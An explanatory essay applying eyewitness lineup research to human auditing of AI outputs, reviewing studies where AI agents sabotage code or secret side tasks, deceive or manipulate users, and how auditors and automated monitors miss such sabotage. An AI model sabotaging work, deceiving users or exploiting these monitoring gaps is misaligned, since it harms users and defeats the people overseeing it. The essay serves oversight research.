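# What eyewitness lineup research can teach people who audit AI outputs for deception

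## What is a police lineup, and what corresponds to it when people review AI outputs?

A police lineup tests whether an eyewitness recognises a particular person as the one who committed a crime. Police show the witness a set of faces, usually in photographs. One face belongs to the suspect, who may be guilty or innocent. The others belong to fillers, people the police know are innocent. The witness may pick a face or reject the lineup by saying that the culprit is not there. American police normally use one suspect and five fillers, often arranged in two rows of three and nicknamed a "six-pack". British lineups commonly have nine faces. Research on witnesses' mistakes grew rapidly from the 1970s. According to the National Academies' *Reference Guide on Eyewitness Identification* (2025), written for American judges, DNA testing has cleared more than 375 convicted people in the United States,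 and mistaken identifications helped to convict about 70% of them.

People who review the work of AI models can face a similar task. A reviewer may have to decide which of several outputs is sabotaged, if any is. A sabotaged output is AI work that contains a deliberate flaw but is made to look sound. A witness compares faces with a memory of the culprit, whereas a reviewer compares each output with a specification, a written statement of what the work should do. No published experiment appears to have tested police-lineup rules on people auditing AI outputs, so any lessons for reviewers have to be inferred from research on witnesses.

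### What can happen in a lineup

If the suspect committed the crime, the lineup is culprit-present. If the suspect is innocent, so is everyone else in the lineup, and it is culprit-absent. Police in a real case do not know which kind they have put together. The witness can give three possible answers to either kind, so there are six possible outcomes.

| The witness | Culprit-present lineup | Culprit-absent lineup | What the police learn |
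|---|---|---|---|
| picks the suspect | correct identification | false identification | they cannot tell which of the two happened |
| picks a filler | filler pick | filler pick | the witness is wrong |
| rejects the lineup | miss | correct rejection | they cannot tell which of the two happened |

The National Research Council's *Identifying the Culprit* (2014) uses a simpler scheme, in which the witness sorts each person into guilty or innocent and the outcome is a hit, false alarm, miss or correct rejection. This is enough for many statistical purposes, but it has no separate category for filler picks, the only answers that police can mark as wrong without knowing who committed the crime. Steblay and Wells (2020) make this point about studies of real cases in *Assessment of Bias in Police Lineups*, noting that a suspect pick might be right or wrong but a filler pick is always a mistake.

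A false identification can go undetected for years. The National Academies recount a case in which two witnesses picked Uriah Courtney from a photo lineup after an attack on a teenager. The victim at first called his photograph only "most similar" to her attacker and put her confidence at 60%, but by the trial she was certain. Courtney had served eight years of a life sentence when DNA from her clothing excluded him and led to another man, who lived near the scene. If either witness had picked a filler, the detectives would have known immediately that this witness was wrong.

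Known errors are useful only if someone records them. Steblay and Wells cite a 2013 national survey in which 37% of American police agencies admitted writing no report when a witness did not identify the suspect in a lineup. In studies of actual cases, about 60% of lineups end that way. At that rate, these agencies have no report on most of their lineups, including every one in which the witness was known to be wrong.

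### What the police control

Psychologists divide the influences on a witness's accuracy into estimator variables and system variables, a distinction Gary Wells introduced in 1978. Estimator variables are features of the event and the people in it, such as the light, the distance, how long the culprit's face was in view, whether there was a weapon, and how frightened the witness was. Nobody can change these afterwards, only estimate their effect. System variables are those the justice system controls, such as the choice of fillers, the instructions, and whether the witness sees the faces together or one at a time.

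What the police do can affect even factors that seem to belong to the witness, such as confidence. *Eyewitness Identification Procedures* (Wells, Small and colleagues, 1998) points out that an officer can raise a witness's confidence by remarking, "Good, you identified the suspect." *Eyewitness suspect identification* (Lindsay, Wixted and colleagues, 2025) describes an emerging consensus that the link between confidence and accuracy also depends on how the police chose the suspect and how they designed and ran the test.

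Advice to police therefore concentrates on system variables. Wells and colleagues, writing for the American Psychology-Law Society, proposed four rules, covering the person who runs the lineup, the instructions, the fillers and the recording of confidence. Later reviews added to them. A lineup that follows the combined advice has these features:

- It contains one suspect and at least five fillers.
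- The fillers fit the witness's description of the culprit, so that the suspect does not stand out.
- The officer running it does not know which face is the suspect's, and tells the witness so.
- The officer warns the witness that the culprit may not be there.
- The witness states a level of confidence at the time of the decision, before anyone comments on it.
- A video camera records the whole procedure.
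- The police had evidence against the suspect, and wrote it down, before they built the lineup.
- The witness has not already seen the suspect in a mug shot or an earlier lineup.

A robbery case described by Wells and colleagues illustrates why the officer who runs a lineup should not know which person is the suspect. A detective meant to put his suspect, James Washington, in position three of a six-photo lineup, but someone had given him a photograph of a different man, who was not a suspect. The witness picked number three anyway. One of the researchers later asked 50 people which face in the lineup most resembled Washington, and none of them chose the man the witness had picked. The researchers could see only one plausible explanation, that the detective had steered the witness, perhaps without meaning to. This is one anecdote, and in 1998 they knew of no study that had measured such steering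 in real cases, though the National Academies now cite many experiments in support of the rule. The steering came to light because the wrong photograph had produced a lineup in which everyone was innocent, whereas with the right photograph the same pick would have looked like a correct identification.

### Six versions of one code change

Suppose a company wants to add a password-reset feature to its website, and each reset link must work only once. A model whose honesty is in doubt wrote one of six versions of the code, and the other five come from sources that the company's engineers trust and have checked. The model's version may be fine, or it may hide a flaw that lets a link work twice, so that anyone who finds an old email can take over the account. A reviewer reads all six and either names the sabotaged version or answers that there is none.

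| Part | Police lineup | Code audit |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect | the person the police suspect | the doubtful model's version |
| Fillers | five people known to be innocent | five versions known to be honest |
| Judge | the witness | the reviewer |
| Person running the test | the officer | whoever assembles the set and hands it over |
| Standard of comparison | a memory of the culprit | the specification |
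| Estimator variables | light, distance, stress, time in view | subtlety of the flaw, length of the change |
| System variables | fillers, instructions, blinding | the same, plus reading time and testing tools |

The possible outcomes are the same as in a police lineup. If the reviewer picks the model's version, the company cannot yet tell whether the identification is correct. If the reviewer picks one of the five checked versions, the company knows that the reviewer has mistaken an honest version for a deceptive one.

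Some entries fit less well than others. Viewing time is an estimator variable for a witness, and the National Academies cite an estimate that over a third of eyewitness reports rest on less than a minute's view. A reviewer can reread the code for as long as the budget allows, so the organiser controls viewing time. "Innocent" is also a looser word for code than for people, because a version written in good faith can still contain an accidental bug. A reviewer who accuses that version of sabotage is wrong but may still have found something worth fixing. A filler pick is a known error only to the extent that the engineers' checking was sound, so choosing the honest versions is a problem in its own right.

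Ordinary code review, where one person reads one change, resembles what police call a showup, where the witness sees the suspect alone and answers yes or no. Wells and colleagues object that the witness in a showup can tell whom the police suspect, and that showups produced more false identifications in experiments than properly built lineups. They also object that a showup has no fillers, people known to be innocent, whose selection police would recognise at once as a mistake. Code review also lacks fillers. It is probably less suggestive than a showup, since a programmer who reviews changes all day has little reason to think that any particular one is under suspicion. But it would be just as suggestive if a reviewer were given a single file and asked whether the model had sabotaged it.

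### When every option is a suspect

The password example depends on having five versions that somebody can vouch for, and an auditor may not have them. The model under suspicion might have written all six versions, or six untrusted models might have written one each. Any version could then be the deceptive one. Lineup researchers call this the all-suspect design, and they call the kind described so far the single-suspect design. Some police departments have used all-suspect lineups, and there are signs that police do not always realize how much this changes the risk.

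A lineup made up entirely of suspects puts innocent suspects at greater risk than one with a single suspect among fillers, who are known to be innocent. Take a lineup of *n* faces in which everyone is innocent and nobody stands out, and let *c* be the probability that the witness picks someone. With a single suspect, the probability that the witness picks an innocent suspect is *c*/*n*, because the other picks land on fillers. With *n* suspects, it is *c*. If 60% of witnesses pick someone from a set of six, the two probabilities are 10% and 60%, even though the witnesses behave identically. In the all-suspect lineup, every mistaken pick lands on somebody the police might charge, and they can't tell from the pick that it is a mistake, as they could if the witness had picked a filler.

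One argument for filling a lineup with suspects is that it may be more likely to contain the culprit. An example with invented numbers shows when this matters. Suppose that when the culprit is present, a witness picks him 60% of the time and an innocent person 20% of the time. When he is absent, the witness picks someone 60% of the time, with each of the six faces equally likely to be chosen.

Suppose that exactly one of six employees must have committed a theft, and no evidence points to one more than another. If the lineup contains all six, its accusations are right 75% of the time (60 out of 80). A lineup of one employee and five outsiders has only a one-in-six chance of containing the thief, and its accusations against the employee are right about 55% of the time. But suppose instead that the police have enough evidence against one man to put his chance of guilt at 50%, and that adding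 five more suspects on a hunch raises the chance that the culprit is present to only 60%. Accusations from the single-suspect lineup are then right 86% of the time, compared with 50% for the all-suspect lineup.

An auditor will seldom know, as the employer does, that exactly one of six is guilty. Police also normally use a lineup to look for one culprit, but a model that sabotages a coding task once may do so in all six attempts, which the arithmetic does not account for. If every version of the code accepts a reset link twice, none will stand out when the auditor compares them, and the auditor can find the problem only by checking them against the specification.

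When police cannot avoid having several suspects, lineup researchers have recommended mixing them with fillers or first showing the witness a blank lineup, which contains no suspect. Wells and colleagues distinguish this from the ordinary culprit-absent lineup, which contains an innocent suspect. In the code audit, a blank set would be six checked versions, shown under the usual instructions. If the reviewer accused any of them, the auditors would know the accusation was wrong. A set of five checked versions and an honest one from the doubtful model also contains no deceptive version, but in a live audit nobody knows that.

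### A memory and a specification

The National Academies separate decisions that compare two things in view (which light is brighter?) from decisions that compare a thing in view with a remembered one (does this taste like chicken?). A witness compares a face with a remembered one, while a reviewer has the code and the specification side by side. Both comparisons produce evidence that varies in strength, and both people must turn it into a yes or a no by applying a criterion, the strength of evidence they require before accusing anyone. So there is reason to expect that whatever shifts a witness's criterion, such as a wish to help the police, could shift a reviewer's too. Memory errors, such as forgetting a face or confusing it with one in an old mug shot, are much less likely to have a counterpart in a reviewer's work.

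A witness looks for the face that matches a description of the guilty party, whereas a reviewer looks for the version that doesn't match a specification of sound work. The reviewer therefore has no description of the sabotage, but can often prove an accusation in a way that a witness cannot. Someone who says that version four accepts a link twice can run version four and click the link twice. An accusation that doesn't identify a particular flaw is as hard to check as a witness's. So is a rejection, because a hundred passed tests don't prove that a flaw is absent.

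The case for applying a lineup rule to audits is stronger when the rule does not depend on the judge's memory. Wells and colleagues base their recommendations partly on theories of memory and social influence, partly on eyewitness experiments, and partly on the logic of testing. They liken a lineup to an experiment in which the police have a hypothesis (that the suspect is the culprit), collect materials, instruct a subject, record a response and interpret it. An audit fits this description equally well, and its hypothesis is that the model's version is sabotaged. Keeping the organiser blind, including options known to be innocent, and recording the answer before anyone reacts to it all guard against a badly run test, whether or not the judge is relying on memory. Forensic examiners and statisticians have already adapted lineups for judges who never saw a culprit. The case is weaker for the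 rule against showing a witness the same suspect twice, because that rule rests largely on the finding that a viewing can alter the memory being tested. A reviewer's specification does not change between viewings, although a reviewer who has already accused one version may be reluctant to retract the accusation.

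## How well do people find deceptive or sabotaged AI output?

Researchers who test people on deceptive AI output have usually shown them one output at a time with no fillers, as in a showup. The results give auditors some idea of how well people detect deception without lineup rules.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested 420 people on a wide range of questions, including 306 transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They had some experience evaluating AI models but were not experts. Three to five of them judged each transcript, and the researchers took the majority answer. The researchers also gave each transcript to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, 20 times and took its majority answer.

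The transcripts came from three existing tests of AI deception:

- In Hidden Agenda, an AI tutor has a secret goal, such as getting the user to click a suspicious link.
- In Web of Lies, the user discusses factual questions with an assistant that is either honest or under instructions to defend wrong answers.
- In SHADE-Arena, an AI agent does an office task, such as organising email or booking travel, and has a harmful second task to complete in secret.

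Xu and colleagues removed the model's private reasoning from the transcripts participants read because it made the deception too easy to spot. Participants answered one question about each transcript: "Is the AI assistant's behavior suspicious?" There were two possible answers, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| | Hidden Agenda | Web of Lies | SHADE-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts scored | 60 | 60 | 64 |
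| Majority of participants | 83.3% | 73.3% | 42.2% |
| Individual participants | 77.8% | 73.3% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 81.7% | 81.7% | 57.8% |
| Answering "yes" every time | about 64% | about 67% | about 67% |

Participants beat the model only on Hidden Agenda, by one transcript (50 correct versus 49). On SHADE-Arena, the closest of the three to the sabotage an auditor would worry about, they did worse than chance.

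### Accuracy mixes two kinds of error

The last row of the table shows the score a person would get by accusing every assistant of deception. It is well above 50% because most of the transcripts were deceptive: 64 of 100 in Hidden Agenda, 67 of 100 in Web of Lies and 71 of 106 in SHADE-Arena. Xu and colleagues scored people on a 60% sample of each set and do not report how many transcripts in the sample were deceptive. If they drew the sample at random, its share of deceptive transcripts is probably within eight percentage points of the share in the full set.

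Let *p* be the share of deceptive transcripts, *h* the share of those that people accuse, and *f* the share of honest transcripts that they accuse. Then

accuracy = *p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*).

Someone who cannot tell guilty agents from innocent ones accuses both equally often, so *h* = *f*. On SHADE-Arena, such a person would score 33% by never accusing, 67% by always accusing, and something in between by accusing some of the time. Accusing about 27% of the transcripts at random would produce the participants' 42.2%. They may therefore have scored below 50% only because they were reluctant to accuse in a set where most of the agents were guilty, rather than because they mistook signs of guilt for signs of innocence. Guessing could also produce GPT-5-mini's 57.8%.

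The formula also puts the share of sabotage that participants caught between about 14%, if they accused no honest agents, and about 63%, if they accused every honest agent. Even at the higher rate, the majority missed more than a third of the sabotaged transcripts.

Web of Lies leaves more room for doubt because Xu and colleagues report only overall accuracy, which was 73.3%. That score could come from people who caught 60% of the dishonest assistants and never accused an honest one, or from people who caught all of the dishonest assistants but also accused 81% of the honest ones. A company would probably prefer to hire the first group.

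### Where the honest transcripts came from

An honest transcript in these tests corresponds to a culprit-absent lineup, and accusing it counts as a false identification. The test is fair only if the honest transcripts really are honest and differ from the deceptive ones in no other way. Xu and colleagues obtained their honest transcripts in a different way for each set.

Web of Lies drew its honest examples at random from real conversations with honest assistants, which is the cleanest of the three methods. It selected the deceptive conversations more narrowly, keeping only those in which the user had either given up a correct answer or lost more than 20% of their confidence in it. Participants were therefore judging lies that had already persuaded somebody, but they could look things up on the internet, so some of the task was ordinary fact-checking.

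Hidden Agenda had no ready-made honest conversations, so the researchers built them from the first three turns of deceptive ones. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then wrote 7 to 12 further turns for both the user and the tutor, which kept the length and structure similar. As a result, a real person wrote the user's messages in the deceptive transcripts, while a model wrote most of them in the honest ones. A participant who noticed that some users wrote like a chatbot could have sorted the transcripts without judging the tutor. Nobody has shown that participants did this, but they scored highest on the set of transcripts where it was possible.

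Some of the errors on SHADE-Arena may come from how the transcripts were labeled. Xu and colleagues called a transcript deceptive if the agent completed both its ordinary task and its harmful one, and honest if it completed only the ordinary one. An agent that tried to do harm and failed would therefore count as honest, and a participant who noticed the attempt and answered "yes" would be marked wrong. The labels can't explain all the errors, because participants caught at most 63% of the sabotage even if they accused every "honest" agent.

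### Whether a second model helps

If people and models make different mistakes, an auditor might combine their judgments. In SHADE-Arena, the participants were better at spotting things that look like everyday fraud, while GPT-5-mini was better at checking whether each action matched the instructions. They disagreed on about 60% of the transcripts, and at least one of them was right on 79.7%. Two judges guessing independently, one right 42.2% of the time and the other 57.8%, would do almost as well, with at least one right answer on 76% of transcripts.

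An auditor would also need to know which of the two to believe. Xu and colleagues tried to use GPT-5-mini's confidence to decide this. They measured the result by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect signal scores 1 and a useless one 0.5. The best method scored 0.81 across all the subjects they tested, from science questions to reading comprehension, but no method scored above 0.53 on the three deception sets. The participants also rated their own confidence from 0 to 100. The model's results don't show whether those ratings were any more useful.

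The researchers also tried splitting each question into smaller ones. GPT-5-mini wrote the subtasks, answered those where its confidence was high, passed the rest to a person, and combined the answers. This helped with questions that required looking up several facts in turn. On deception, the method got all 17 scored transcripts wrong, including some that unaided participants had judged correctly. The model had written subtasks about the topic of the conversation and left out the question about the assistant. In one case, a tutor was trying to get a user to click a malicious link while they talked about gardening, and the model produced ten subtasks on topics such as weeds and ways to deter cats. A system that always answered "not suspicious" would have been right about the honest assistants, so a score of zero suggests that some of the combined answers did not address the question.

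The way auditors divide up their work can cause them to miss problems. If six reviewers each confirm that one function of a program does what its comment describes, they may never consider whether the program as a whole does something it shouldn't.

### The comparison with human liars

Psychologists have spent much longer testing how well people detect human lies. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled results from 206 documents covering 24,483 people who judged truths and lies without training or special aids. On average, they were right 54% of the time. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies. Psychologists call this tendency to believe others truth bias.

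One explanation is truth-default theory, which Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) summarise in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*. According to this theory, people assume honesty because most of what they hear is honest, and become suspicious only when something prompts them, such as an inconsistency or a warning from a third party. Professional experience seems to help only a little. In one comparison the paper cites, untrained judges were right 54.7% of the time and experts 59.4%.

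The 54% average depends on the mix of lies and truths, which is usually half and half in these experiments. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data with this even split in mind. With no change in skill, the same judges would score about 60% if one statement in ten were a lie, and about 52% on the mix that Xu and colleagues used.

Truth bias would explain the SHADE-Arena result, where participants scored like people who seldom accuse. Another of Xu and colleagues' experiments, which showed participants the model's two most likely answers before they gave their own, also hints at truth bias. In six deception cases, seeing those answers changed the majority's answer from wrong to right, and the assistant was deceptive in all six. But about two-thirds of the transcripts were deceptive anyway, so six out of six could easily be luck.

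The other two sets fit the theory less well. By the formula above, participants must have caught at least 60% of the dishonest assistants in Web of Lies and 74% in Hidden Agenda, compared with 47% of human lies. They had more evidence than someone watching a stranger talk, since a transcript can contain an odd request or a false statement they can look up. The experimenters also asked them directly whether the behaviour was suspicious, and truth-default theory predicts that such a prompt weakens the assumption of honesty. Auditors get this kind of prompt with every assignment. The 54% figure is therefore a poor forecast of how well they will do, but it is a good reason to check whether they accuse too rarely.

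People can be reluctant to accuse someone of lying even when clearly prompted to. Loconte and colleagues gave 373 people written statements, half of them false, about events such as operations and car accidents, along with the verdict of a fictitious AI lie detector. People departed further from more confident verdicts, especially verdicts that the writer had lied. The researchers suggest that people overrate their own ability to spot lies and that calling someone a liar has unpleasant social consequences. Those consequences are presumably milder when the accused is software, so the effect may be weaker in an audit.

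### Experiments that include honest AI

If every assistant in an experiment is deceptive, the experiment can't show how often people accuse an honest one. A few recent studies include an honest group. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people make imaginary decisions about either purchases or emotional problems with a chatbot's help. Some used a neutral chatbot, and others used one of two versions with a hidden aim of steering them towards a harmful option. In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful choice about 42% of the time with either manipulative version and 12.8% of the time with the neutral one.

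Afterwards the participants gave feedback, and the researchers counted how many mentioned hidden motives without being asked. In the purchasing scenarios, nobody suspected the neutral chatbot, while 13.2% and 28.9% suspected the two manipulative ones. In the emotional scenarios, 2.5% suspected the neutral chatbot and 8.1% and 9.7% suspected the manipulative ones, a difference that could be due to chance. So people who are not looking for deception seldom report it, though they also make very few false accusations.

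A larger study, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), shows more clearly where people go wrong. In it, 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. When a chatbot actively promoted those titles, 61.2% of people chose one, but only 22.3% reported noticing any bias. Among those who did notice, about 80% of the titles they named as promoted were sponsored. In lineup terms, most of the failures were misses, and few were filler picks. The study had no honest group in which an accusation would have been false, because the comparison groups also had sponsored titles, which appeared first in the results. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) gave programmers a mixture closer to what auditors face, in which an agent's work was correct, silently flawed or visibly failing.

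The most encouraging result comes from *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic trained three versions of one of its Claude models to sabotage the company's work and compared them with two benign versions. An automated auditor tested all five and produced about 2,100 transcripts. Bowman, who did not know which versions were which, then had two hours to study the results. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign version. Someone guessing at random would get all five right once in 32 attempts, or once in ten if they knew that exactly three were saboteurs. This was one trial with one expert, so it can't give an error rate.

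The automated auditor working alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged damning transcripts from the other two, but averaging the scores over thousands of conversations hid them, and Bowman found them by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. The averages were unhelpful partly because the benign versions also misbehaved more than the Claude models that Anthropic sells. If the researchers had used one of the commercial models as the honest comparison, the scores alone would have exposed all three saboteurs. The difficulty of the audit therefore depended on the choice of honest models as well as on the saboteurs.

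Bowman's task was easier in two ways than the one Xu and colleagues set. He could search many transcripts for a single clear act of sabotage, while their participants had to judge each transcript on its own. The saboteurs he was looking for were also overt, meaning the researchers had not trained them to hide what they were doing. Treutlein and colleagues expect sabotage that looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to find, because no single transcript would prove it and an auditor might have to compare a model's average performance over many tasks.

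## Why do people accuse an innocent option when the culprit is absent?

A witness may pick an innocent person because nobody else in the lineup looks more like the culprit. Psychologists call this a relative judgement, in which the witness compares the faces with one another and chooses the closest match. Colloff, Wade and Strange compare this to a student answering a multiple-choice question by picking the option that looks most like the right answer. In an absolute judgement, the witness compares each face with the memory of the culprit and picks one only if the match is good enough. Relative judgement can work well when the culprit is in the lineup, but if he is absent, some other face is still the closest match, and the comparison gives the witness no reason to reject everyone.

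### Taking the culprit out of the lineup

In an experiment published in 1993, Gary Wells staged a crime for 200 witnesses and then told all of them that the culprit might not be in the lineup. Half of them, chosen at random, saw six photographs including the culprit's. The other half saw the same lineup without the culprit's photograph and with nothing in its place, a design known as removal without replacement. Wells and colleagues give the results:

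| Witnesses who picked | With the culprit | Without the culprit |
|---|---|---|
| the culprit | 54% | – |
| the filler in position two | 13% | 38% |
| one of the other four fillers | 12% | 30% |
| nobody | 21% | 32% |

If the 54% of witnesses who picked the culprit had recognised him and would have accepted nobody else, removing him would have raised rejections from 21% to 75%. Rejections rose to only 32%, while filler picks rose from 25% to 68%. The two lineups were shown to different people, so nobody knows what any one witness would have done. But the comparison suggests that about four in five of those who picked the culprit (43 of the 54 percentage points) would otherwise have picked someone innocent. More than half of the added filler picks went to the man in position two, presumably because he looked the most like the culprit of those who remained.

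Witnesses' own accounts also support this explanation. In two studies that Wells and colleagues cite, witnesses who said they chose by elimination made more false identifications than those who said they recognised a face at once. This is weaker evidence, because a poor memory could lead a witness both to use elimination and to identify the wrong person.

In a German experiment, people often picked someone from a lineup even when every face was a poor match. *Experimental validation of a multinomial processing tree model for analyzing eyewitness identification decisions* (Winter, Menne and colleagues, 2022) describes how participants watched a video of football hooligans abusing a man at a bus stop, then viewed four lineups, two of which contained a culprit. For some participants, the researchers added large birthmarks to every face in the culprit-absent lineups, which should have ruled everyone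 out. When participants saw all six faces together, they still picked someone from 44% of these lineups, compared with 51% of the unedited ones.

### Comparison or threshold?

Wells's result has another explanation. Suppose a witness scores each face out of ten for how well it matches her memory, and picks the best one if it scores at least five. The culprit scores eight, the man in position two scores six, and nobody else scores above three. She picks the culprit. If the culprit is removed, she picks the man in position two, whose score was already above her threshold. She used the same absolute standard both times, and compared scores only to find the highest. The prediction of 75% rejections holds only if no filler would have passed the witness's threshold.

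Gronlund, Mickes and colleagues (2015) make this objection in *Conducting an Eyewitness Lineup*. They report that a computer model of witnesses using only absolute judgements nearly reproduced Wells's figures. So Wells's experiment shows that witnesses move to the next-best face, but not how they decide.

A better test is to make the fillers less plausible and see whether people pick less often. They should if they use a fixed threshold, because fewer faces can pass it, but not necessarily if they use relative judgement, because some face is still the closest. Wells and two colleagues tried this with culprit-absent lineups in 1993, and witnesses picked someone just as often when only one face fitted the culprit's description as when all of them did. When Winter and colleagues put birthmarks on every face except the suspect's, participants picked someone from culprit-absent lineups about as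 often as before (42%, compared with 44%), but they picked the innocent suspect twice as often (16%, compared with 8%). Both results favour relative judgement, unless witnesses lower their threshold when the choices are poor.

The dispute over relative judgement is hard to settle. Gronlund and colleagues describe simulations in which a witness who relied 75% on relative judgement produced almost the same pattern of correct and false identifications as one who didn't use it at all. McAdoo and Gronlund (2016), in *Relative judgment theory and the mediation of facial recognition*, also note that nobody had specified the idea formally. There are now several precise versions of the decision rule. Yang, Burke and Healy (2025), in *A multi-item signal detection theory model for eyewitness identification*, review models in which the witness considers the best match alone, its lead over the next best,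 or its lead over the average face. They base their own model on a threshold for the best match. Some researchers even think comparing faces helps witnesses tell the guilty from the innocent.

The disagreement matters most when choosing a remedy. If comparison causes the false identifications, a procedure that discourages it might prevent them with little loss of correct identifications. If witnesses apply a threshold, anything that makes them stricter will also prevent some correct identifications.

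### Warning the witness

The simplest remedy is to tell the witness that the culprit may not be there. Roy Malpass and Patricia Devine tested this in 1981 with 100 people who had seen a staged act of vandalism. According to Florida Tech's *Eyewitness Errors*, a man hired by the researchers walked into a lecture and argued with the instructor. The witnesses later viewed live lineups. Some received instructions implying that the vandal was present and an answer form with no "none of these" option. Others were told that he might be absent, and their form included the option. When he was absent, 78% of the first group picked someone, compared with 33% of the second. When he was present, 87% of the warned witnesses still identified him.

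Malpass and Devine changed the instructions and the form together, so we can't tell from their experiment how much either contributed. Their comparison group also received a misleading hint, which is worse than no warning. With 100 witnesses divided among four conditions, each percentage is based on about 25 people.

Wells and colleagues cite a 1997 review by Nancy Steblay, which seemed to confirm that warnings reduce picks from culprit-absent lineups without affecting correct identifications. Gronlund and colleagues argue that the review exaggerated the benefit by treating filler picks as false identifications. Suppose the share of witnesses who pick someone from a six-person lineup falls from 78% to 33%. If nobody stands out, the risk to an innocent suspect falls from 13% to 5.5%, a drop of 7.5 percentage points rather than 45. The full 45 points would count if everyone in the lineup were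 a suspect, because every pick would then land on a suspect.

Gronlund and colleagues also report that Malpass and Devine's result was more favourable to the warning than 89% of the studies in a later analysis. Across all the studies, they conclude that warnings make witnesses more cautious but no better at telling the guilty from the innocent. The reviews deserve some caution, because the National Research Council examined several, on topics including instructions and blinding, and found that none met all current standards for reviews.

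### Stronger warnings and smaller lineups

In recent German experiments, Winter and colleagues tested a blunter warning, that the culprit is probably absent. They told some participants that each lineup was likely to include a culprit and that they simply had to choose him. They told others that a culprit was unlikely to be there and that they should choose only if very certain. When participants saw all six faces at once, the "unlikely" group picked someone from 37% of the culprit-absent lineups, compared with 56% for the "likely" group. The "unlikely" group also identified the culprit less often when he was present, 32% of the time compared with 38%.

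Therre, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *On the possible advantages of combining small lineups*, compared the "unlikely" wording with the ordinary warning, in lineups of three and six. In the second of their two experiments, 1,027 people saw the faces together:

| Lineup and instruction | Picked the culprit when present | Picked the innocent suspect when the culprit was absent | Picked anyone when the culprit was absent |
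|---|---|---|---|
| Six faces, "may be absent" | 36% | 12% | 47% |
| Six faces, "unlikely" | 29% | 8% | 30% |
| Three faces, "may be absent" | 49% | 18% | 45% |
| Three faces, "unlikely" | 43% | 15% | 33% |

In six-face lineups, the stronger warning prevented about five false identifications per hundred lineups when the culprit was absent, but it also prevented between seven and eight correct identifications per hundred when the culprit was present. Whether the stronger warning is worth using depends on how serious each error is and how often the culprit is present.

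The lost identifications would matter less if they had been lucky guesses. Therre and colleagues used a model that separates detection from guessing. If *d* is the probability that a witness detects the culprit, *g* the probability that a witness who doesn't detect him picks someone anyway, and *n* the number of faces, then

probability of picking the culprit = *d* + (1 − *d*) × *g*/*n*.

The full model adds small corrections, including one for a suspect who stands out. With six faces and the ordinary warning, the researchers estimated *d* at 0.28 and *g* at 0.45. The stronger warning reduced *g* to 0.29. If *d* had stayed the same, the culprit would have lost only about two of those seven or eight identifications. But the estimate of *d* also fell, to 0.21, a drop just short of statistical significance. The groups who heard "unlikely" had the lower estimate of *d* in all six comparisons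 across the researchers' two experiments and Winter and colleagues' one, although the researchers concluded that the warning left detection unchanged. The warning probably prevents some real recognitions as well as lucky guesses, as a threshold account would predict.

Smaller lineups helped witnesses find the culprit but put innocent suspects at more risk. When the culprit was absent, participants picked someone about as often from three faces as from six. With three faces there were fewer fillers, so a mistaken pick was more likely to fall on the innocent suspect. The similar pick rates also count against the idea that witnesses apply a fixed threshold to each face. If each face had its own independent chance of passing, a 45% pick rate with three faces would imply about 70% with six. Witnesses may become stricter when they have more faces to consider.

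Therre and colleagues suggest combining three faces with the "unlikely" instruction. This raised correct identifications to 43%, from 36% with six faces and the ordinary warning. They treat the false identification rates, 15% and 12%, as equal because the difference wasn't statistically significant, but the data can't rule out a rise of several percentage points. In their other experiment, which showed the faces one at a time, the false identification rates were almost identical.

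### What the administrator knows

A warning is of little use if the person giving it shows the witness whom to pick. An officer who knows who the suspect is might, even without meaning to, lean forward when the witness reaches that face or suggest another look when the witness mentions someone else. In-Mind's *Would you recognize the perpetrator?* adds that witnesses can probably tell whether the officer knows who the suspect is, which would give them a reason to watch for a reaction. A reaction after the choice may also raise the witness's confidence. The Association for Psychological Science's *Injecting Science Into Police Lineups* reports that Wells consulted on a case in which detectives clapped when the witness pointed to the suspect.

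An officer who doesn't know who the suspect is can't give this kind of hint. When Gronlund and colleagues reviewed the rule, there was little evidence for it from lineups themselves. In a 1999 experiment that used only culprit-absent lineups, blind administration reduced false identifications when witnesses saw the faces one at a time, but not when they saw them together. This may be because an administrator who shows one face at a time knows which face the witness is judging. A 2009 study found a higher ratio of correct to false identifications with blind administrators. Another study that year concluded that blinding would not remove every kind of influence. A blind officer can still urge a hesitant witness to pick someone. Gronlund and colleagues attribute the rule's standing mainly to the success of blind testing in medicine and psychology.

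### What the DNA exonerations show

Two witnesses wrongly identified Uriah Courtney in lineups run by an officer who knew which photograph was his. The fillers were also poorly chosen, since the witnesses had described a man with a goatee and three of the five fillers had no facial hair. We can't tell which fault, if either, led to the mistake.

The same difficulty affects the statistics on people cleared by DNA. Wells and colleagues found mistaken identifications in 36 of the first 40 American cases, or 90%. The share has fallen as the list has grown. Clark's *Blackstone and the Balance of Eyewitness Identification Evidence* puts it at about 75% of 261 cases, and Therre (2025) cites 63% from 2024 data. Mistaken identifications have helped convict many innocent people, but that doesn't mean most identifications are wrong. Clark points out that the share of wrongful convictions involving a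 mistaken identification differs from the share of identifications that are mistaken.

The cases are also an unusual sample. DNA can clear someone only if the culprit left biological evidence, which most crimes don't provide. Nearly all of the first 40 cases involved rape or other sexual assault, crimes in which a surviving victim has often seen the attacker. The Association for Psychological Science's *Convicted by Memory, Exonerated by Science* reports 254 cases in which misidentification was the main cause of the conviction, but only 104 in which it was the sole cause.

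They examined 57 of those 104 closely and were concerned to find instructions that made witnesses feel they had to choose. Researchers can use such files to decide what to test, but not to show that the instructions caused the errors. As Clark explains, a factor present in 20% of false identifications might also be present in 20% of correct ones. To learn whether a factor causes errors, researchers need to compare its effects when the suspect is guilty and when he is innocent, which they can do in experiments.

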